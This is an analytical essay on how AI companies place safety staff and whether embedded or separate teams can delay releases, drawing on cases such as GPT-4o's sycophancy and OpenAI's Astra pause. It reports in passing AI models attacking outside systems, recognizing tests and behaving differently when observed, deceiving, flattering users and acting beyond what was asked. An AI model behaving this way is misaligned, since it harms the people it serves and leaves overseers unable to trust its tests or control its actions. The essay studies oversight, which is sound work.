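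The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House used weaker wording for the board, saying companies "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by the same date to review compliance, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

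Under this timetable, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they will audit against are due. That could be useful if they help write demanding standards, although they would then be judging their own work. They have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The internal team's job also looks different in December, when the White House said the team and the auditor would "monitor model safety." In September, the team was to check other people's controls. A company could meet the December version by naming a safety team it already has. Neither passage requires the team to be separate from research, so OpenAI could probably name the safety staff who now work under its head of research.

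SpaceX, which owns xAI, has more left to do. Musk signed for xAI in September, seven months after defending its lack of a safety department, and SpaceX attended the December meeting. Its board committee may also struggle to be independent of Musk in practice, because he can elect most of the directors.

### How the checks can fail

In a 2018 article, Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya examined the three lines model in banking. Davies once ran Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was among the first to mention the model in print. One of their worries was that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is," as Schuett quotes them. A trader assumes the risk department will catch a bad position, the risk department assumes audit will, and the auditors assume the first two have done their jobs. Davies and Zhivitskaya called the model's effectiveness untested, but they still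 thought it the most carefully worked-out system of its kind and doubted that adding more lines would improve it.

Checkers who rely on each other may become less careful, but several of them can still catch more flaws than one careful checker. Suppose that a team, a safety group and an outside evaluator would each catch 80 percent of serious flaws if they worked alone. If they work independently, fewer than one flaw in a hundred will get past all three. If each relaxes because of the others and catches only 50 percent, together they miss one in eight, while a single careful checker would miss one in five. Each one's catch rate would have to fall below about 42 percent before the three together did worse than that single checker.

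Checks work much worse if the checkers all depend on the same information. If the safety group and the evaluator look only at problems the team reports, and the team fails to report one in five, they will miss at least one in five however carefully they work. Zhivitskaya found this problem in banks, where a second line might not realize it saw only what the first line chose to show it. An AI company can partly avoid this problem by giving the safety group its own copy of each model, its own computing power and access to the training logs. But wider access also means more people could leak or steal the company's secrets, so managers have a defensible reason to refuse.

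Staff in the separate group need to be able to interpret what they are given access to. Two other critics of the model in finance, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, wrote in 2015 that second-line staff often lacked the skills to challenge the business. The problem may be severe at AI companies, because the people who best understand post-training can usually earn more doing it than checking it, and enjoy it more. A company could have builders spend a year in the safety group. They would know where to look for problems, but they would also be judging friends whose team they expected to rejoin.

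Arndorfer and Minto also found that second-line staff were too close to the people who made the money, and thought they could pick up the same appetite for risk. This is the main danger with embedded staff. A researcher who has spent six months helping a team finish a model will want it to be released, even if someone outside the team decides the researcher's promotion. For a similar reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations full-time at power plants may stay at the same one. An AI company could rotate its embedded staff too, but it would lose some of the knowledge of a team's code and habits that it had embedded them to gain.

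Having two managers causes its own problems. Victor Maas and Michal Matějka (2009) surveyed controllers, the accountants who help run a business unit and also vouch for its figures to headquarters. Controllers felt more torn between the two roles when their company put more weight on their duty to headquarters, and this conflict was associated with more misreporting, not the more honest reporting one might expect. A survey can't show which caused which, and headquarters may have stressed that duty more in units it already distrusted. But a controller who depends on a unit's managers for information every day may find it easier to fudge a number than to argue with them. An embedded tester could similarly understate the water-utility flaw by calling it "moderate."

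## Whether working inside training and product teams gives safety staff more influence

Defenders of integration expect safety staff inside research and product teams to get more of their methods into released models, because the people building a model tend to use the work of people they know. But changing a model takes a different kind of influence from delaying its release. A researcher who persuades a post-training team to add a filter may have no say over the launch date. The four arrangements imply different predictions about each kind of influence.

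| Arrangement | Getting methods into models | Deciding whether and when to ship |
|---|---|---|
| No separate department | Builders use most good methods because they invent them | Builders delay a launch when they see a good reason |
| Merged into research | Specialists' methods ship sooner and more often than a separate team's | A research head who understands the flaw delays when it is worth it |
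| Dedicated team with its own authority | A separate team's methods ship if leaders back them, and some would not exist otherwise | Companies rarely delay unless someone outside research can insist |
| Inside teams, with a separate check | Staff inside the teams get most methods adopted | The separate group causes most of the delays |

There is fairly good evidence that safety staff influence methods, at least for methods that succeeded. There is much less evidence about their influence on launches, because companies seldom announce that a safety researcher delayed one.

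### How InstructGPT reached customers

The most successful method to come from safety staff is learning from human feedback. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its main model in 2020, to predict the next word on a web page, so a customer who asked it to explain something to a child might get back a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a fix. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

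The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. On tasks that called for answers based only on a text in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also somewhat less toxic but no less biased.

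The InstructGPT paper describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, a specialist group led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. But the team worked close to the product. Most of its prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and Fraser Kelton and Peter Welinder, who co-wrote the paper, worked on the company's products. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who paid to use its models. Later that year it trained ChatGPT with much the same method.

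A product manager had little reason to refuse InstructGPT, because customers preferred it and training its largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. InstructGPT did worse on some standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in.

InstructGPT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that builders ignore specialist teams, though this team had unusually good access to customers and their data. It doesn't show whether such teams can delay a launch, because the method improved OpenAI's product.

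### Methods adopted in 2025 and 2026

The safe-completions training in GPT-5 also suited the product, since users got a partly helpful answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic adopted a method that suited its product much less. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check prompts and answers against written rules about what is allowed. In automated tests, the filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model and blocked a few more harmless requests.

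Anthropic put filters of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stronger safeguards once the company could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers had a working method, and the policy gave the company a reason to use it. A product team would probably not have volunteered to raise its computing costs by a quarter. The researchers later made the method suit the product too. The second version, which Anthropic described in early 2026, added only about 1 percent to computing costs.

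Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model as it works out an answer, took longer to affect products. Before the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its staff noticed that the model often recognized tests as tests, which made its good behavior in them less reassuring. When interpretability researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind listed this work, in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, among the case studies that had influenced his team's change of direction. The work gave Anthropic a better idea of what it was releasing.

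Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026 the company was running production monitors based on the team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. The team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Their use in production is good evidence that a specialist team's basic research can reach a product after several years. But the team also announced that it would focus less on fully explaining neural networks and more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It now chooses its projects partly by how soon they will be useful, as a team inside a product group would.

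These cases can't show how often each kind of team succeeds, because developers don't publish lists of the safety methods they tried and dropped.

### What responsible-AI staff have reported

Most research on this kind of influence concerns "responsible AI" staff, who work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety at ordinary technology companies. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and on interviews with 17 people who handled ethics at well-known companies, either as a formal duty or as a personal mission. The interviewees knew that engineers would skip any step that felt like a pointless obstacle. One senior research leader said, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to."

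Ethics staff therefore favored checklists and software tools like those engineers already used. The companies gave more resources to fast work with measurable results, and Metcalf and colleagues worried that this made ethics staff better at fitting in and reduced "the capacity to object". They also noted that companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch, so outsiders may not see an ethics team's biggest successes.

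For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Interviewees embedded in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, even when these measures didn't fit. When asked about an ideal future, interviewees wanted responsible-AI work in every part of product development, as defenders of integration do. Most also wanted mandatory reviews before new features launch.

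Rakova and colleagues then held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several of the 13 groups asked for a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. People who choose to attend such a workshop will naturally favor a veto. The interviewees are better evidence, because some of them already worked inside product teams and still wanted something more.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, and practice has changed since then. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, engineers who tested models for unfairness usually did so on their own initiative or in response to a scandal. From 2023 onward, more interviewees described routine tests and jobs devoted to this work. Deng and colleagues concluded that this work is more likely to last when companies build it into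 product reviews, model evaluations and launch decisions than when it is an optional extra.

More than 120 of the 161 studies nevertheless reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Deng and colleagues recommended integrating the work but also wanted named owners, dedicated staff and a way to raise concerns with senior people. Their proposal is closer to a separate check than to merging everything into research. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but are not independent of it.

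The review's evidence comes mostly from asking people. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, and only two studies used controlled experiments. Few covered generative AI. Deng and colleagues called for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ.

Two studies from 2025 show why separate groups can struggle. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on observations of three governance team meetings and eight project team meetings at a technology organization. The researchers had planned to improve the governance team's checklists and templates, but found a bigger problem in that practitioners felt these had little to do with them and resisted using them. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming, or attacking a model to find its flaws. They also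 found resistance and inertia, and recommended red teaming throughout development. However, only about six of the 17 worked inside technology companies, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Both studies support involving safety staff early. They are weaker evidence against a dedicated team with real authority, because engineers can ignore a template much more easily than a hold on their launch.

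### Influence over whether to ship

Safety staff may have the most influence over a product before anyone has built it. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes practitioners who weighed ethical risks alongside commercial goals when comparing ideas for AI products, and who rejected some ideas mainly for ethical reasons. A separate team that saw only finished products would have missed this chance, which favors integration. But an unbuilt idea has no launch date or waiting customers, so it is probably easier to reject than a finished product.

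People who object late have a harder time changing a decision, even when they have good access. In April 2025, expert testers had doubts about a flattering version of GPT-4o but could not persuade OpenAI to delay its release.

A few months later, in July 2025, Sam Altman did postpone the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. The case for caution was unusually strong because OpenAI could not have taken the model back once people had copies. The model came out in August. OpenAI did not disclose who had asked for the delay or whom that person reported to, so the delay can't be attributed to either integrated or dedicated safety teams.

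### Microsoft and Meta disperse their teams

If integration increases influence, safety staff should gain influence when a company breaks up their central team and moves them into development teams. Microsoft and Meta both did this, though neither case isolates the effect of integration.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Microsoft cut the team to about seven in October 2022 and moved most of the others to other parts of the company. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He described the change as "putting more of the energy within the individual product teams." The remaining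 members said they were too few to carry out their plans, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023.

The team's influence had been limited even before the cuts. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text, could copy living artists' styles, and it proposed blocking prompts that used their names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking those prompts, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made some other change. Either way, the team was still separate when it gave the warning, so the episode suggests that separate teams have limited influence when they can only advise.

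No public account describes what happened to the twenty or so people who moved. One former employee said that product staff used to read Microsoft's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." Microsoft may have lost little if the people who moved kept explaining how the principles applied from inside product teams, but if their new managers gave them ordinary product work, most of the team's influence disappeared in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and later reported that its responsible-AI staff had grown from 350 to more than 400, though headcount is a poor measure of influence.

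Meta had already moved its Responsible AI team once, in 2022, when it put most of its AI teams under product departments. It did so because its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, thought the old structure made it hard to turn research into products. But *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* noted that Responsible AI went to a department that made tools for nonprofits. Meta's managers evidently believed that working with a product team helps research get adopted, but they didn't give that advantage to the people who worked on bias in its models.

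In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team. Most members joined the generative AI group and others went to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said that the members would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company and that the change would help it "better scale to meet our future needs", as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Business Insider had reported earlier that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length to get anything done, so Meta, like Microsoft, broke up a team that was already weak.

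Later events at Meta are mixed evidence. About three weeks after the split, the company released Llama Guard, a free model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. Defenders of integration would hope for this kind of tool, but Meta must have started work on it before the split. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them. It is not publicly known whether former members of the Responsible AI team saw the rules or objected to them.

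### Security champions

Software companies have spent much longer trying to get developers to care about security. Many put a specialist in each development team or train one of its developers as a "security champion". *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which drew on practitioners' webinars, describes champions as developers who pay special attention to security and share what they know. One speaker stressed that champions should know the limits of their knowledge and when to call in the security team. The security team does less of the daily work and more oversight. This resembles putting safety staff inside teams and having a separate group check them.

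There is little good evidence on whether teams with champions ship fewer vulnerabilities than similar teams without them. The academic evidence consists mostly of practitioners' descriptions, and many of the impressive figures come from companies that sell security products. Two measured results on related questions are still helpful.

*Security Incentivization* (2026) tested the effect of paying developers small amounts for writing secure code. The median density of security issues was 0.05 in the teams that could earn the payments and 0.08 in the others. If the payments had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in thirty. Both groups' code grew at a similar rate, so the paid teams did not simply write less. The experiment changed the teams' incentives without adding a specialist to any of them. An AI company that embeds a safety researcher in a team but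 rewards everyone else for launching on time may therefore benefit less than it expects.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that software packages with more good security practices also had more reported vulnerabilities. This is probably because popular, well-maintained packages attract more people who look for vulnerabilities and report them, not because the practices cause vulnerabilities. Similarly, an AI team with a good embedded tester will probably report more flaws than a team without one. A company that compared teams by counting reported flaws could therefore wrongly conclude that embedding testers makes its systems less safe.

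### Why adoption rates flatter integration

Counting adopted methods can also mislead, because builders readily accept safety work that suits the product, and staff who need the builders' goodwill have a reason to propose that kind of work. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), based on an assessment of several semi-independent business units, found that fitting into teams' existing work mattered more than policy mandates. This is useful advice for getting a tool adopted, but some safety measures are meant to interrupt existing work and so can't fit into it.

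*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that about 80 percent of surveyed product managers who worked with generative AI had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice. This high rate can hide how little some managers did, because attending a training course was enough to qualify. Of those surveyed, 43 percent had attended one, while only 30 percent had tested for bias. In interviews, managers also described taking small steps that seemed less risky to them than larger interventions. These steps did some good, but they are weak evidence that the same managers would accept a riskier intervention.

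An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose integrated staff and a separate team each make 100 safety proposals, but the separate team makes many more that would delay or weaken the product. Builders adopt 20 percent of those proposals and 80 percent of the ones that suit the product, no matter who makes them.

| | Integrated staff | Separate team |
|---|---|---|
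| Proposals that suit the product | 90 | 40 |
| Costly proposals | 10 | 60 |
| Adopted proposals that suit the product | 72 | 32 |
| Adopted costly proposals | 2 | 12 |
| Overall adoption rate | 74% | 44% |

The integrated staff look far more influential, although any given proposal is equally likely to be adopted whichever group makes it. The separate team also gets six times as many costly proposals adopted. A defender of integration could reply that builders won't treat the two groups equally. If builders resent the separate team enough to accept only 3 percent of its costly proposals, it loses its advantage on these. Superalignment's trouble getting chips shows that this can happen.

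The integrated staff's 72 easy successes may also prevent more harm than the separate team's 12 hard ones. InstructGPT suited the product, and it improved the behavior of models that hundreds of millions of people later used. Reducing the burden of a safety measure until nobody objects to it is also a valuable skill, as the second version of Anthropic's filters showed. So the selection problem doesn't prove that separate teams do more good, but it does mean that a high adoption rate is a reason to integrate only if the worst dangers have fixes that builders are happy to accept.

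The tester who finds the water-utility flaw has one proposal of each kind, the quick filter and the two weeks of new training. An embedded tester might get the filter adopted that afternoon and never bring up the training. The company would then record that its builders adopted a safety proposal within hours, even though a patient attacker could still get past the filter.

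## Whether integrated safety staff can still object to a release

If the tester who found the water-utility flaw wants two weeks of new training, someone has to delay the launch. Getting that delay takes an objection, which can fail at any of five steps. A person has to notice the problem and then report it. Someone with the power to delay the release has to hear about it and then do so. Afterwards the objector has to keep their job and standing, or few colleagues will object in the future.

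| Step | How working inside the team helps | How it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Staff see the training data, the rewards and early versions | After months with a model, they may stop noticing its oddities |
| Saying so | They can mention a doubt casually before it becomes a complaint | The person they tell may decide their promotion |
| Being heard | The team's leader knows them and understands the point | The leader may not pass it on |
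| Delaying the release | A leader who runs research can move people onto the fix | The same leader has promised a launch date |
| Keeping one's position | Teammates know the objector's other work | Teammates may blame the objector for the delay |

If integration doubled the chance that someone notices a flaw but halved the chance that a manager delays the launch for it, the company would stop no more bad launches than before. The table leaves out one advantage of integrated staff, which is that they can fix many flaws in the week they find them, without anyone needing to object to the release.

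### The flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI has described one failed objection in unusual detail. It began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

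OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback and did not mention any doubts before the launch. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who talk to each new version before launch, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Automated tests had mostly gone well, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update because of the testers' doubts but decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

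The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. A reprint of the Times article, Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes how the company narrowed many candidate versions down to a few and tested them on users. Four employees said users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then said HH felt off.

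The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times report, the team found HH too "sycophantic", and management approved it anyway to favor engagement. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk for some time, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if team members used the word in conversation but not in their test reports. The managers' decision is easier to understand if the testers had only a vague feeling than if managers overruled a specific warning.

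### Structure, measurement or authority

OpenAI's measurements failed to capture the problem. It had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process, so the testers had no score to cite. The A/B test was also a poor way to settle this dispute. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model will do well when a company asks users which version they prefer. The good result was partly caused by the flaw, but OpenAI treated it as evidence against the people who had noticed something wrong.

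Lack of authority was also a problem. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up answers, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. The testers could only offer an opinion, and the company had no rule about how much weight to give it. Waiting would have caused fairly little disruption, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o. A week might have been enough to write a rough test for flattery.

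The case for blaming structure is weaker. The testers worked close to the product, noticed a problem, reported it, and were heard before the launch. Integration should help most with those last three steps, but the objection still did not stop the launch. A separate safety team might not have stopped it either. OpenAI did not treat flattery as a safety problem that could block a launch, so even a team with full power to stop dangerous models might well have considered this one outside its remit, unless that remit covered the model's personality.

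OpenAI changed its launch rules but announced no change to reporting lines. It promised to approve a model's behavior explicitly before each launch and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block one. It also committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. Had it applied that rule in April, the testers' doubts might have stopped the release. But OpenAI did not say who could invoke the rule or how strong a tester's doubt had to be, so a manager who wants to launch can still decide that the doubt is too weak to block it.

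### How OpenAI slowed Astra

By August 2026 OpenAI's safety teams were part of its research organization, so the company's next big decision was an early test of this structure. On August 7 it announced that its model Astra might have "critical" hacking ability and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

This was one of several overlapping delays. OpenAI had already restricted its research systems after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. At a security conference in early August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement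 learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored models. Mia Glaese, who led both research and safety, said, "We are very far from everything running back to normal," according to the news site Forkast. A research executive who cared only about speed would have had little reason to accept this, so the episode is evidence that a merged organization can stop work.

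The slowdown is much weaker evidence that someone inside a merged organization can object and win. OpenAI wrote that "we" had reached the conclusion about Astra, without naming a person or committee, and TNW noted that the company had not said who made the August decision. Formally, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he named. Altman defended the slowdown on X, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained it to reporters. Either of them may have wanted it from the start. A safety researcher may also have argued for it for weeks. Nothing public shows whether any executive had to change their mind.

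The circumstances also made it easy to argue for slowing down. OpenAI had a written rule for critical models, test results, and a recent embarrassing incident of the same general kind, about which House Democrats were demanding answers. OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was sure. It stopped work in August on a suspicion, which it had declined to do for GPT-4o, and confirmed the critical rating only on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). But a tester whose doubt fits no category in the framework would have a much harder time arguing for a delay.

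The delay was also short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. The delay may have been long enough, since OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, while its previous model had tried in 56 percent of runs. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra made unauthorized attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. OpenAI itself had judged the danger, the safeguards and when to resume, and outside testers soon found behavior that its tests had missed or underestimated.

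Written rules may have mattered more than reporting lines here. Anthropic's testing teams are more separate from the people who train its models, but in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause training. In August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Eadicicco reported that it later paused the general release of new advanced models anyway.

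OpenAI has also changed its rule for when automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. The monitors page the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff are therefore expected to stop when they are unsure, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI went ahead with a launch despite doubts. However, the rule covers only automated alarms, not concerns raised by staff, and each team may leave the decision to the others unless one of them is responsible for stopping the run.

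### A canceled release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

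This is a stronger case than August, when critical hacking ability triggered a rule that OpenAI had written in advance. Deception was one of the behavior problems that OpenAI had only tracked until the GPT-4o episode. In 2025 it promised to let such problems block a launch, and this time deception did. The timing was also bad for OpenAI, which was about to hold its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic.

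Jackson expected skeptics to suspect a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to safety worries. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model, so it gave up one release but can still use most of the work.

Jain reported to research, and the company still canceled the launch of GPT-6.1, so the reporting line did not prevent a stop. It is harder to say how the reporting line would affect a less popular objection. GPT-6.1 had scored badly on alignment tests and the previous version was already on sale, so executives may have agreed readily, though Jain may have had to persuade them. Jackson complained that a company with strong financial reasons to release a model should not be the one deciding whether it is safe.

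### What objecting costs

The last step, keeping one's position, is the hardest to see from outside. Sanna Ali and colleagues studied it in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) by interviewing technology workers whose job was to get AI ethics into products. They called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to win support personally. The companies had ethics policies but gave the workers little formal power to apply them, so they relied on charm, persistence and friendly contacts.

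The interviews revealed three main obstacles. Companies organized their work around product launches, which left little room for ethics. They rewarded measurable results, and ethical harm is hard to measure. They also reorganized often, so workers kept losing the contacts and knowledge their influence depended on. With so little support from the company, anyone who raised a problem took a considerable personal risk, which seemed to be greater for people from marginalized backgrounds.

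All three obstacles fit what later happened at OpenAI. The GPT-4o testers had a launch approaching and no measurements to support them. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team followed a reorganization that would have broken up many working relationships, whether or not the team still exists. But Ali and colleagues studied ethics staff before the current race between frontier developers, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. They also didn't compare these staff with others who worked in a separate department. Their study shows how people with little formal authority can end up exposed, but not that moving them to a separate department would protect them.

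Members of separate safety teams have run into trouble too. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. He later said that a major reason was a memo he had shared with board members about the company's weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his firing. That summer, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of the Preparedness team. A former senior employee found this especially alarming and told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role with any power. That is one person's opinion, but it suggests how colleagues may interpret such a move even if the company had harmless reasons for it.

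Safety researchers at frontier developers are better protected than most employees because rival companies want to hire them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who can easily leave an organization may not bother to complain, although threatening to leave can give a complaint more force. Jan Leike's resignation in 2024 drew wide attention to his criticisms. But if a junior tester who knows of a flaw leaves quietly for a better job, the company may never learn that the tester had an objection.

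### Less time to find anything

Testers can't object to flaws that nobody has had time to find. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester calling the change "reckless". Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

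OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and relied on automated tools and on tests of nearly finished models. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were "really rigorous". This defense is partly reasonable, since a computer can run a set of questions in an afternoon where people once took weeks, and an update to an existing model may need less work than GPT-4, which was a large jump. But automated tests mostly find problems someone has already thought to look for. Probing a model for surprises takes experts longer and is harder to speed up.

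The loss falls mainly on rare flaws. Suppose ten people test a model, and they would need 20 days of work between them, on average, to find a common flaw and 200 to find a rare one. If their discoveries come at random, the chances are:

| Time allowed | Common flaw found | Rare flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | 92% | 22% |
| 6 months (125 working days) | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

A manager who looked only at common flaws could honestly report that faster testing still caught nearly everything.

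The report is hard to dismiss because it has eight sources, but their accounts can't show how much each test had shrunk or whether OpenAI missed anything as a result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the company update its *Preparedness Framework* that month, but wrote that it had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Testing such a version can reveal what a determined user might get out of a model, so without that test, a tester may see no reason to object to a release.

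Testers noticed something odd about the flattering GPT-4o update, which came out about two weeks after the Financial Times report on shorter tests. More testing time would have helped mainly if someone had used it to measure what seemed odd to the testers.

### How to interpret silence

If OpenAI published a list of its last twenty launches with no recorded safety objection to any of them, readers would not know whether to be reassured. The models might have been fine, or integrated staff might have found the serious flaws early and fixed them, as defenders of integration hope. But people might also have noticed flaws and kept quiet, or the company might have lacked the time to look for problems. An outsider can't distinguish these cases by counting objections.

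A lack of objections is more worrying when serious flaws are common before launch. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a serious flaw remains shortly before three launches in ten, and that staff would object to 80 percent of these flaws. Ten launches in a row without an objection would then happen only about 6 percent of the time. If staff would object to just 10 percent of the flaws, it would happen about 74 percent of the time. Ten launches without an objection would therefore be good evidence that staff are failing to notice flaws or to speak up. But if only one launch in a hundred has such a flaw, the two probabilities become 92 and 99 percent, and an outsider learns almost nothing from the lack of objections. Flaws discovered after launch give a rough minimum for how common they are. A company with no internal objections and repeated public failures should therefore worry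 people more than one with many of both.

OpenAI's former employment terms made silence even harder to interpret. Until May 2024 the company had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported on this, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Former employees who stayed quiet before then may have had no complaints or may have been protecting shares worth a great deal of money.

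Some records inside a company would separate the explanations better:

| Record | If there was no problem | If staff repaired it early | If people suppressed dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated log of concerns, with who received each one | Few concerns, mostly minor | Many concerns, with fixes soon after | Few concerns, though staff mention more in anonymous surveys |
| Test results for each version of the model | Good from the start | Poor at first, better after a specific fix | Still poor at launch, or missing because someone dropped the test |
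| Drafts of the safety report | Few changes | Changes follow new results | Warnings become milder without new results |
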